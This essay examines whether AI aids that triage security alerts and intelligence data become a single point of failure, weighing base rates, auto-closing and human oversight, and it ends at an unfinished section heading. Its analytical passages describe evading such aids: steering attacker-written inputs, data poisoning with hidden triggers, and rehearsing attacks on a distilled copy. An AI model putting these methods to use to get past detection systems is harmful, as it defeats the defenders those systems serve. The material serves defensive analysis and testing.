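# Does AI that relieves overloaded analysts create a single point of failure?

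## How AI is used to relieve overloaded analysts

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computer systems and handles alerts from monitoring software. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and there are usually far more than the team can examine carefully. Some teams now give part of this work to AI, and intelligence agencies are doing the same with intercepted messages and satellite images. Such an AI system, called an *aid* here, takes over or supports a task that people do badly when overloaded. An attacker who can fool the aid may no longer need to fool anyone else.

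When an employee reports a suspicious email that seems to come from Microsoft 365 and asks them to sign in again, the report raises an alert that joins a queue. Without automated help, an analyst eventually opens the alert, reads the email, checks the sender's address, looks up the link in databases of known malicious sites and perhaps opens the attachment on an isolated machine to see what it does. The analyst then closes the alert or passes it on for a fuller investigation. Microsoft estimates that an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to establish that such an email is harmless, as Petri reported in *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025).

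For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues placed two researchers as working analysts in a university's security operations centre for about fourteen months. To resolve a typical network alert there, an analyst looked up the outside address in reputation services, searched the logs for the internal machine that had contacted it, traced that machine to a registered device and traced the device to its owner. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and only a small fraction of the time judging whether the intrusion was real.

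Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, a commercial product built on a large language model, starts work on the same email as soon as the alert exists. It analyses the text, runs links and files in a safe environment, examines screenshots, compares the results with threat intelligence and other data from the organisation's systems, and writes a verdict with reasons. The agent closes the case if the verdict is "false alarm" and leaves it open for an analyst if the verdict is "malicious". An analyst can still look up a closed case, read the reasoning and change the classification, but the process does not require it. Microsoft is now extending the agent, in preview, to alerts about cloud systems and user accounts, such as a wave of password guesses or signs that someone has disabled a security tool.

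### Why rare threats are hard to sort

*Triage* is the first sorting of incoming items into those to investigate and those to close. A *miss* is a real threat that the sorter judges harmless, and a *false alarm* is a harmless item that the sorter judges a threat. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that these errors have unequal consequences, since a false alarm uses up an analyst's attention, whereas a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack behind it continues. A team could avoid misses in triage by escalating everything, but that would not relieve its analysts.

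The trade-off is so harsh because the *base rate*, the share of incoming items that are real threats, is low. If 1,000 items arrive in a day and 10 are real, the base rate is 1%. (*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption in security operations, uses a thousand alerts a day as its baseline for a large enterprise; the median organisation gets roughly 100.) A sorter, human or machine, that recognises 90% of real threats and wrongly flags 10% of harmless items will flag 9 real threats and 99 harmless items, so about one in twelve flagged items is real. It closes the other 892, including one real threat, and the only sure way to find that one is to go through all 892 again.

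Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The sorter in the example gets 900 of the 1,000 items right, but one that closed everything unread would get 990 right while missing all ten threats. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit Axelsson with formalising the underlying problem as the base-rate fallacy, in which even a highly accurate classifier produces more false alarms than a team can handle when real attacks are rare enough.

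Actual base rates vary widely. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft trial that used 93 emails drawn at random from those the company's employees had reported. Expert graders found 11 of them malicious, about 12%. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed four years of network alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where a nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were related to a successful attack. At that base rate, the sorter in the example would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every real alert it caught.

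Yang and colleagues also found several kinds of harmless alert. Nearly half of the alerts were what security teams call benign triggers, where the detection rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. At least another 27% came from real attacks that had failed. Recognizing a benign trigger takes local knowledge, which an aid may lack. At the university that Banstola and colleagues studied, the aid marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a type of network tunnel that is normal on a campus where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but none of the aid's tools could have provided that information.

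Missing one alert also doesn't always mean missing the attack, because an attack can set off many alerts. After an intruder took over a database server at the supercomputing centre in 2021, the server set off more than a thousand alerts, each another chance to notice the intrusion. Those extra chances help much less if a single sorter misclassifies all the alerts for the same reason.

People seem to get worse at detecting threats as threats get rarer. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites earlier results suggesting this happens with malicious emails. A low base rate therefore raises the share of alerts that are false and also seems to reduce analysts' attention. The loss of attention is the better argument for an aid, because software does not become less attentive after hundreds of items.

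### Three arrangements of aid and people

Ndichu and colleagues classify alert-screening tools by the stage of work they support: filtering alerts out, ranking them, linking related ones, or helping an analyst interpret them. When considering attacks, it is more useful to ask what happens to an alert after the tool judges it harmless.

In the mildest arrangement, the aid only sorts the queue, putting the most likely threats at the top, and people work down from there. One group of analysts in Bono's trial worked almost this way. They received a queue with the suspected emails first, did not know that an aid had sorted it, and judged every email in it. When somebody reaches the bottom of the queue, a wrong verdict by the aid only causes delay. If the team has time for only 200 of the day's 1,000 items, the order determines which 800 nobody reads.

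Alternatively, the aid advises an analyst who still reads every item, at least formally. At the university, for example, the aid gathered the evidence and drafted a report, but it had read-only access to the centre's systems and could not close a ticket, so an analyst had to decide and file the report. The weakness of this arrangement is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict, or the absence of one, instead of checking the evidence. If the bias is strong enough, the aid in effect makes the decision and the analyst only signs it. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed the threat more often than analysts working without the aid.

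*Auto-closing* goes furthest, because the aid closes items it classifies as harmless without a person reading them. According to Bono, the Microsoft product currently works this way. The approach is attractive because, by Microsoft's own count, more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations are false positives. In the 1,000-item example, analysts would read only 108 items, and nobody would read the other 892, which include one attack.

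A *single point of failure* is a part whose failure is enough to make the whole system fail. When the AI closes alerts automatically, it is clearly one for the triage step, because one wrong verdict is enough to dismiss a real attack. It is less clear whether it is one for the organisation's whole defence. A mail filter might have stopped the message earlier, and other monitoring might notice the intruder later. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues compared with the alert logs, 4 did not appear in the network alerts, but the centre still learned of them and investigated. These other layers help only to the extent that they do not rely on the same AI, which is a reason to watch what happens as one agent moves beyond email to handle cloud and account alerts too.

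### Ordinary and chosen threats

The 90% in the example is an average over *ordinary threats*, meaning threats as they happen to arrive. It is a poor guide to how well the aid catches a *chosen threat*, which is one designed by someone who knows how the aid behaves. If a sorter misses one ordinary threat in ten, the chance of getting through still varies between attackers. Most will fail almost every time, but an attacker who has worked out which sort of email the sorter misses can send only that sort, and may succeed almost every time.

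This kind of knowledge is valuable enough that Banstola and colleagues withheld their aid's source code and instructions. These set out which sources the centre consults for which alerts, what evidence is enough and when to abandon a line of inquiry. Publishing them would have shown outsiders where the centre might have blind spots.

Human analysts have blind spots too. An intruder on that campus who used the same kind of tunnel as the students would probably have looked like a student to the analysts as well. The difference, if there is one, is that an AI aid is more consistent. Analysts differ from one another and vary over the day, so an attacker cannot be sure who will open the alert or how closely that person will look. An aid assesses every item in much the same way, and a commercial aid may do so at many organisations at once.

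### The same problem in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have to sort intercepts and images, much as a security operations centre sorts alerts. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* describes US agencies that collect unprecedented amounts of data while buyouts and early retirements shrink the pool of experienced analysts. The National Security Agency (NSA), whose daily intake includes intercepted foreign communications, wants AI to help triage much more of it, its cybersecurity chief David Imbordino told DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works with imagery and maps, has asked companies for AI that detects changes on the ground anywhere in the world, according to Vance (2026), in *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT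 Change Detection Solutions*. If the AI misses something, nobody translates the conversation or looks at the new building. Threats chosen to escape detection are, if anything, the normal case, since the people under observation often work hard to hide what they are doing.

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that a human will always need to "double-, triple-check" the models' output, Executive Gov reported. He was talking about compliance with the law, so his remark does not necessarily mean that the aid only advises. Checking the output also does not catch what a model omits. If an aid ranks an intercept as unimportant, there may be no output for anyone to check.

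An official told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that Maven, the US military's AI-enabled system for analysing data, has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems. A single system is easier to use and maintain, but consolidation also removes any chance that one system would catch what another had missed. It is hard to know from outside how often the earlier systems did this.

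### The question and three answers to it

An AI aid can reduce the average number of missed threats while letting a capable attacker achieve more. In an invented example, overloaded analysts miss four in ten real threats, whoever sends them. An aid that closes alerts automatically misses only one in ten ordinary threats, but eight in ten threats chosen to evade it. The organisation is then much safer against nearly everyone, but twice as exposed to the attacker it has most reason to fear. A test on last year's alerts would show only the improvement. Whether real aids behave like this has to be tested, and the fair comparison is with the overloaded team that the aid relieves, because a rested team that reads everything closely was not an available alternative.

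One view is that the AI aid becomes the target, because an attacker who learns to defeat it can do so again wherever it runs. Another is that attackers could often get through without fooling anyone even before the aid was introduced, because overloaded analysts left so many alerts unexamined. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. A third view is that the outcome depends on how people and the aid work together, so the same aid can be a safeguard in one centre and a single point of failure in another.

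## The view that the aid becomes the target

The view that an AI aid becomes the target comes mostly from people who write about military and intelligence work, where analysts can assume that someone is trying to deceive them. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy, with consequences for civilian data use too. They write that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting AI systems that support military decisions, and that even Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target US bases.

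China's armed forces already practise deceiving an opponent's AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise in the Gobi Desert in which one side's guns seemed to wipe out the other side's artillery. The defenders had filled the range with decoys that imitated real units and misled the attackers' sensors and AI-assisted targeting. By firing at the decoys, the attackers gave away their positions and lost more than half their guns. Decoys fooled gunners long before AI, so the exercise is better evidence of intent than of a weakness peculiar to machines. The intent does seem clear, because Chinese military writers list an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power as three sets of targets. In the United States, the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* considers covert US action to make adversaries' AI unreliable,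 and warns that the same techniques could compromise American intelligence and targeting systems.

### The argument in four premises

Different writers supply different parts of the argument. Put together and applied to triage, it runs like this:

1. The aid reads material that outsiders write, so an attacker can choose what to put in front of it.
2. One model reads everything, so a flaw that an attacker finds once works wherever the model runs.
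3. People stop reading what the aid closes, so nobody notices when an attacker uses the flaw.
4. An attacker can practise against a copy, so looking for the flaw costs little and gives no warning.

If all of this is true, a capable attacker can know before sending a threat that it will get through, and the organisation has no step at which it would find out. Each premise is an empirical claim, and the argument is much weaker if even one is false. Without a copy to practise on, for example, the attacker has to experiment on the live system and may get caught. If people still read the closed items carefully, the attacker has to fool them too.

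### Material that outsiders write

Aids that sort reported emails or intercepted messages have to read material written by outsiders, which an attacker can exploit in two ways. *Steering* means shaping the material an aid reads so that the aid reaches the verdict the attacker wants. The attacker might word an email in a certain way or change how a vehicle looks on radar. *Data poisoning* happens earlier and means planting material in the data a model learns from, or in reference sources it consults later.

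Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, explains why poisoning appeals to an attacker. A poisoner may only need to leave corrupted material where future AI systems are likely to collect it, whereas most hacking requires access to a protected system and most propaganda has to reach and persuade a person. Hershkovitz warns that poisoned data could create blind spots in the models that detect malware and phishing, or cause an image classifier to miss enemy forces. Satellite imagery is especially exposed because the classifier's reports are often hard to check on the ground.

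A poisoned model may also work normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a pattern painted on vehicles or a kind of radio interference that occurs only in wartime. Routine tests do not contain the trigger, so a good score on last year's data would not rule out poisoning.

There is much less evidence that anyone has blinded a working triage aid in this way. None of Hershkovitz's four main cases involves an aid that sorts alerts or intelligence. They are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, whose behaviour users quickly redirected in 2016; manipulations of Wikipedia and of LAION, a large collection of images used for training; the Russian-linked Pravda network, which spreads propaganda where AI developers may collect it; and a 2018 study of models that recommend doses of the blood thinner warfarin. In Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, Mark Ginsberg cites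 research in which as few as 250 malicious documents compromised a large model, and an audit that found Pravda material in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. Ginsberg concedes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has met the problem in its own systems.

There is little doubt that outsiders write the material, but it is unclear how much control this gives them. To test whether they can steer the aid, a red team (testers who play the attacker) can keep the threat the same and rewrite everything else that an attacker controls. If the aid then missed no more threats than usual, the fact that outsiders write the material would be harmless.

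A claim of poisoning is harder to refute, because a tester who does not know the trigger may never set it off. According to Hershkovitz, when less than 1% of the training data is poisoned, many of the best detectors do only slightly better than chance. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has not been poisoned. But the argument should also rely less on a claim that is so hard to refute, and steering better supports the view that the aid becomes the target.

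### One model in many places

US Central Command used a single company's model, Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven platform in the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Hershkovitz calls the danger of such reliance on shared components "one-to-many compromise". Defence and intelligence agencies often adapt publicly available models, so a flaw in the public model can end up inside classified work. The Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* points out that poisoned training data rarely stays in one military system, because military and civilian organisations share and reuse datasets.

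Sharing a model does not by itself change how many organisations an attack gets past on average, but it makes them fail together. Suppose that ten organisations each have a sorter that misses 10% of real threats, and an attacker sends the same malicious email to all ten. If the sorters differ and make their mistakes independently, the email gets past one of them on average, and the other nine can raise the alarm. If all ten use the same aid and it gives the same result everywhere, the email gets past all ten one time in ten and otherwise gets past none, so the average is still one organisation per email.

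The average changes only when the attacker knows beforehand which emails the aid misses. Then all ten let the email through, and none can warn the others. The danger comes from combining a shared model with the attacker's chance to practise against it.

Sharing a model also helps the defenders once they know about a flaw. A vendor may be able to correct it for every customer in one update, whereas hundreds of analysts cannot all drop a bad habit at once. The harm therefore depends largely on how long the flaw stays hidden, which could be a long time if nobody reads what the aid closes. Poisoning is again worse. Ginsberg writes that only complete retraining removes poisoned content from a model, and that developers usually avoid it because of the cost.

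To test the premise, researchers could take emails that fooled the aid at one organisation and run them through the same product at others. If it caught them there about as often as it catches ordinary threats, the flaw would be local and the premise false. This is a real possibility because Microsoft's phishing agent, for example, compares each email with data from the customer's own systems, so the same email could get different verdicts at different organisations.

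### What automation leaves for people to do

The claim that people stop reading what the aid closes draws on much older work than the rest of the argument. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers who consider human operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operators usually have to monitor the automation and take over when it isn't working, and automation makes them worse at both.

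Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argued that after enough time spent only monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people acquire that knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this and, since something has probably gone wrong, needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation would not have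 them.

Monitoring is also difficult. Experiments going back to the 1940s and 1950s had found that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the organisation installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so it is unclear by what standard the operator could judge those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

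Much of this applies to triage. Bainbridge's general point was that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. When an aid closes the routine alerts, analysts see mainly the alarming and doubtful ones, and lose the daily practice that taught them what normal activity looks like. A new analyst at the university that Banstola and colleagues studied, for example, would have fewer chances to learn that students' network tunnels are normal there.

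Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late, and recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A triage aid that misses a threat fails quietly, because the closed alert looks like all the others. Attackers, whom Bainbridge's paper does not discuss, make the problem worse because they can choose the fault and its timing, whereas a plant's faults are unplanned.

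Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the same reasoning to current AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own but ask a person to approve some of them. After enough requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve, and long use of AI may also erode the skills they need to check its work. An analyst short of time may accept a fluent AI summary without checking it, much as a tired one accepts a "harmless" verdict. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, notes that algorithms increasingly determine which information military commanders can see before anyone exercises judgement. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon is trying to keep users of its AI tools sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affect them.

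Some of the evidence in Bainbridge's paper points the other way. In one set of studies, people controlled a simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, which suggests that automation helps most when people are busy, as overloaded analysts are. Bainbridge also quotes an earlier finding that operators left most decisions to the computer when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they had a lot to do. If analysts behaved the same way, they would defer to the aid less when overloaded. This finding may not apply to auto-closing, though, because those operators could see the decisions they were overriding.

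Auto-closing is designed so that people don't read what the aid closes. Where analysts still open every item, researchers can test the premise by planting known threats among the items the aid has marked harmless. The premise would fail if analysts caught as many of these threats as colleagues working without the aid. Bono's Microsoft trial, in which a wrong "harmless" verdict led analysts to miss more threats, suggests they would catch fewer. The claim that skills fade needs a longer test, in which analysts who have used an aid for a year and analysts who have not sort the same alerts unaided.

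### Practising on a copy

Many ways of fooling a neural network start from its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, describe attacks that use these parameters to craft inputs the network will misjudge. Anyone can download the parameters of an openly published model. For a closed model, an attacker can collect many of its answers and train an imitation on them, a technique called distillation. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can therefore extract the logic of the public models underlying the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems. If the target is a commercial product, it may be even simpler for an attacker to become a customer.

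A private copy of the aid is valuable because an attacker can test emails on it without alerting the security team. Suppose an attacker writes 20 versions of a malicious email, each with an independent 10% chance of getting past the aid. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the attacker sent all 20 to the real organisation, they would set off 18 alarms on average, and the security team would know that someone was trying to get in. With a copy, the attacker can discard the failures and send only the version that worked. The versions would not be fully independent, since an aid that recognises one will probably recognise similar ones, but an attacker can also try far more than 20.

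How useful it is to practise on a copy depends on how closely the copy matches the deployed aid. An aid includes instructions, tools and access to the organisation's records as well as the underlying model, so an attacker who has only the public model is practising against part of it. The decisive experiment would be to develop attacks on a copy and try them on the deployed aid. If they worked no better than attacks developed without a copy, practice would be worth little. The premise would also fail if building a good enough copy took so many queries to the live product that its vendor noticed.

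### People have blind spots too

An obvious objection is that human analysts are predictable too. Analysts in the same security operations centre learn from the same colleagues, look up addresses in the same reputation services and get used to the same harmless alerts. Hershkovitz adds that analysts and AI systems both draw on Wikipedia, scientific literature and other public sources, so if someone corrupts those, both "may reason from the same corrupted base". Going back to human triage would not solve that problem.

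People who see the aid as the target can accept all this and still maintain that human blind spots are harder to exploit, because analysts differ. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) defends human variability as an asset without which training, procedures and automation would hardly work, although engineers often treat it as a defect to remove by training and procedure. Attackers also find it difficult to rehearse against people, because they can't privately test a series of emails on the analysts beforehand.

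Researchers could measure how much protection this gives by showing the same carefully designed threats to many analysts and to several installations of the same aid, then comparing how often members of each group make the same mistakes. If the analysts' mistakes overlapped as much as the aid's, the objection would largely succeed, and the aid would differ only in that attackers can practise against it. However, differences between analysts matter only for alerts that somebody opens.

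## The view that overload was already the open door

An overloaded team hurries through some of its alerts and never opens the rest, so it is certain to miss whatever the unopened ones would have revealed. An attacker whose alert goes unopened doesn't need to know anything about language models to escape notice. Proponents of AI triage therefore question what an attacker gains when an AI aid takes over a queue that the team wasn't reading anyway.

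Comparing averages understates the case, because overloaded teams don't choose at random which alerts to skip. According to The Hacker News (2026), they stay within budget by investigating only what looks critical and trusting the severity labels that their tools attach. Those labels are already automated, often by a fixed rule, and an attacker who keeps every step of an intrusion below "high" can expect nobody to look. The four premises about AI aids can then all hold without AI: outsiders produce the activity that the rule judges, many organisations run the same product, people don't read what the rule ranks low, and an attacker can buy a copy to practise on. On this view, the AI aid replaces an older, cruder single point of failure with one that at least examines the evidence.

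### How much goes unread

Most figures on unread alerts come from companies that sell a remedy. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports on a survey by Vectra AI (2026), which sells AI-based threat detection and has launched an AI analyst to combat alert fatigue. The 1,450 security practitioners, team leaders and decision-makers surveyed reported an average of 2,992 alerts a day and left 63% of them unaddressed. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that Prophet Security, which sells AI triage, surveyed 250 security professionals and put the share at 28%. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since an alert that a rule closes automatically could count as addressed but not as investigated.

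An earlier Vectra survey gives another reason to treat these numbers as rough. BetaNews' *71 percent of organizations may have been breached and not know it* reports that analysts in that survey received 4,484 alerts a day and could not cope with 67% of them, which means they handled about 1,480. If they could still handle 1,480, the unread share should have dropped to about half when alerts fell to 2,992, but it hardly moved. The two surveys had different respondents, so this may mean little. It is also what one would expect if people were reporting a general sense of being swamped rather than a count.

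The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, would be a less self-interested source, but its publications don't settle the matter. The estimate that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated comes from the SANS paper by Fuchs. TandemTrace, a company with its own AI platform for security teams, sponsored that paper. SANS's summary of the paper credits the figure to the institute's 2025 survey, but the published survey, Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, doesn't contain it. The next year's edition, Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, gives no share of unread alerts either.

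In the 2025 SANS survey, the most common answer to how many people a security operations centre needs was ten, and 79% of centres ran around the clock. Ten people working 40 hours a week supply about 57 hours of work a day. Spread over Vectra's 2,992 daily alerts, that is 69 seconds per alert, even if all ten did nothing but triage, and far less than the half-hour that one harmless email can take. At the median organisation, which gets about 100 alerts a day, ten people could spend 34 minutes on each, though smaller organisations have smaller teams. Still, severe overload seems to be more a problem of large organisations than a universal one, and the argument from overload is weaker where a team can read its whole queue.

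Unread alerts sometimes matter. In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident. The figure relies on memory, and Prophet has a stake in the result, but it is a more relevant measure of the harm from overload than the share of alerts that go unread, since most of those would have turned out to be harmless.

### How attackers exploited overload before AI

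The crudest method is flooding, in which an attacker sets off so many harmless alerts that the real one sits in a queue nobody finishes. Suppose a team receives 200 alerts a day and can open them all. If an attacker adds another 1,800 and the team picks at random, each alert has only a one in ten chance of being opened that day. Flooding can take little effort, because the detection rules of some widely used products are public and an attacker can produce traffic that matches them. But a flood is conspicuous, so the team may realise that something is wrong even if it can't find what.

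Camouflage avoids that problem. The attacker makes malicious activity resemble the harmless activity that analysts dismiss all day. The more harmless activity analysts have to review, the less time they have to spot the difference.

Repeated false alarms make analysts trust alarms less. An attacker can cause this deliberately, as a burglar might rattle a warehouse door every night until the guard stops coming. Intruders in the retailer Neiman Marcus's systems set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff took for false positives, according to the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2014), in *Target ignored its own warning system*. The intruders may not have planned this, but they benefited from it.

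An AI aid should help most against flooding, provided someone pays for the computing to examine every alert. The benefit against camouflage is less certain. An aid that looks up the evidence for every alert may catch what a hurried analyst would miss, but it may also lack the local knowledge to tell an intruder from a student. Repeated false alarms could also mislead the aid if it learns from alerts that analysts have closed.

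### The Target breach

The best-known example of ignored warnings is the 2013 breach at Target, one of the largest US retailers. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff report, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), draws on press accounts and expert analyses to reconstruct the attack. The intruders reportedly stole a refrigeration contractor's login with a malicious email and entered Target's network in mid-November. They installed software on the tills that copied card details as customers paid. On 30 November they installed another program on a server to send the stolen data out of the network.

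FireEye, Target's system for detecting malicious software, raised an urgent alert when the intruders installed the program and again when they updated it on 2 and 3 December. Target's antivirus software had also flagged the same server around the end of November. Nobody acted on these warnings. Data flowed out for about two weeks, and Target's executives said they learned of the breach only when the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December. The intruders took about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers.

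They also disguised their program as a BMC Software product and sent the data out only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it among the traffic of busy shopping hours.

FireEye could also have deleted the program automatically, but Target's security team had switched that function off. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) relays Bloomberg Businessweek's conclusion that the breach could have been stopped without human action. This is close to an ideal case for people who see overload as the open door, because the machine was right and the people were the weak point. But the team had reason to switch off deletion. Experts quoted in Dissent said most FireEye customers did the same, because the function wrongly flagged harmless data and could halt a company's email and web traffic.

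The breach is weaker evidence for AI triage than it first appears. According to the Star Tribune, the alerts reached Target's security staff in both Bangalore and Minneapolis, and FireEye had already marked them as urgent, so it is not clear that better sorting would have helped. Target's staff disregarded a correct warning, whereas the danger in auto-closing alerts is that the AI wrongly judges one harmless. Automatic deletion would have worked only because FireEye detected the intruders' program. If they had tested it against a copy of FireEye and changed it until it raised no alert, FireEye would not have deleted it and staff would have had no warning.

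### An experiment with 148 analysts

More direct evidence that AI helps analysts comes from *Beyond the Hype* (2025), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The alliance randomly assigned 148 people who work in security operations or incident response to investigate two simulated alerts with or without an AI tool. One alert was for unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other was for a series of failed logins to Microsoft accounts, which suggested that someone was trying stolen passwords. The group with AI finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent also found a productivity gain.

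The tool came from Dropzone AI, which is a corporate member of the alliance and supported the project. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) stated that the company had no influence on the content, but the same press release presents the report as the work of both.

The analysts with AI were more accurate on both alerts, but it is harder to say by how much. The press release reports improvements of 22% for the first alert and 29% for the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy scores of 97% with AI against 86% without it for the first alert, and 85% against 81% for the second, which are relative improvements of only about 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures may reflect different ways of scoring.

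The experiment also bears on fatigue. From the first investigation to the second, the completeness of the work fell by 29% among analysts without AI and by 16% among those with it. This suggests that AI helps people keep up their standards, but the analysts did only two investigations, whereas a shift can bring hundreds of alerts. Dropzone AI also says both alerts had already passed initial triage, so the experiment didn't test the main concern about overload, which is that some alerts are never picked out for investigation.

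### Evidence from breast screening

The best evidence that AI can safely relieve overloaded readers comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, and these specialists are scarce. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported procedure reduced reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers.

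Detecting more cancers doesn't show how many the readers missed. To measure that, the researchers had to wait and count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (93 cancers). The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than without AI, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard.

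The trial showed that the AI procedure was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better. ecancer went too far in reporting that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, since the confidence interval also includes an increase. The evidence of improvement was firmer for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. False alarms were equally common in both groups. These results are impressive given that the AI procedure removed nearly half the reading.

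However, a radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, so it did not test anything like auto-closing. A Spanish trial came closer. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared two procedures on the scans of the same 31,301 women. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, scans that the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second procedure needed 63.6% less work and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, which was too many to meet the trial's standard for recalls. Radiologists had a chance to catch cancers that the AI had dismissed, because they read every scan under the standard procedure. An organisation that auto-closes alerts usually has nobody reading those alerts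 in parallel.

Researchers in England have begun a larger trial at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). But no screening trial can show how AI would fare against attackers, because tumours don't change in response to what the AI misses, whereas attackers can reuse an email that got through.

Doctors can also learn which cancers screening missed, since most are eventually found, whereas an intruder may steal data and leave unnoticed. The Hacker News points out that when teams never investigate low-severity alerts, the threats they miss never surface. The same is true of alerts that an aid closes, so neither an overloaded team nor one that relies on auto-closing can easily measure its miss rate.

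### Do the gains carry over to chosen threats?

Anyone who holds that overload was already the open door still has to show that an aid's gains against ordinary threats extend to attacks chosen to evade it. The gains could plausibly extend that far if analysts used the time the aid frees for threat hunting, which means searching for intruders without waiting for an alert. Crowley's 2026 survey describes hunting as a way to find adversaries who know how to stay below the alerting threshold, so more hunting might set back capable attackers more than ordinary ones. In the 2025 edition, a lack of skilled staff was the main barrier to hunting well.

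Organisations may not use the time that way. In Crowley's 2025 survey, SANS instructor Seth Misenar worries that managers will see AI as a shortcut for filling staffing gaps. There is also little sign that analysts have spare time yet. In Vectra's survey, 95% of teams used AI agents or assistants to some extent, but AI handled only 17% of the workload on average, and most alerts still went unaddressed.

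The gains would also carry over if the aid were harder to beat than the overloaded team, even for an attacker who had studied it. Neither the Cloud Security Alliance's experiment nor the screening trials included an opponent trying to cause a miss. A fair test would have the same skilled attackers target both the unaided team and the aid with methods of their choice, so that they could flood the team with false alarms and practise on a copy of the aid.

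## The view that the arrangement decides, and what accident studies show

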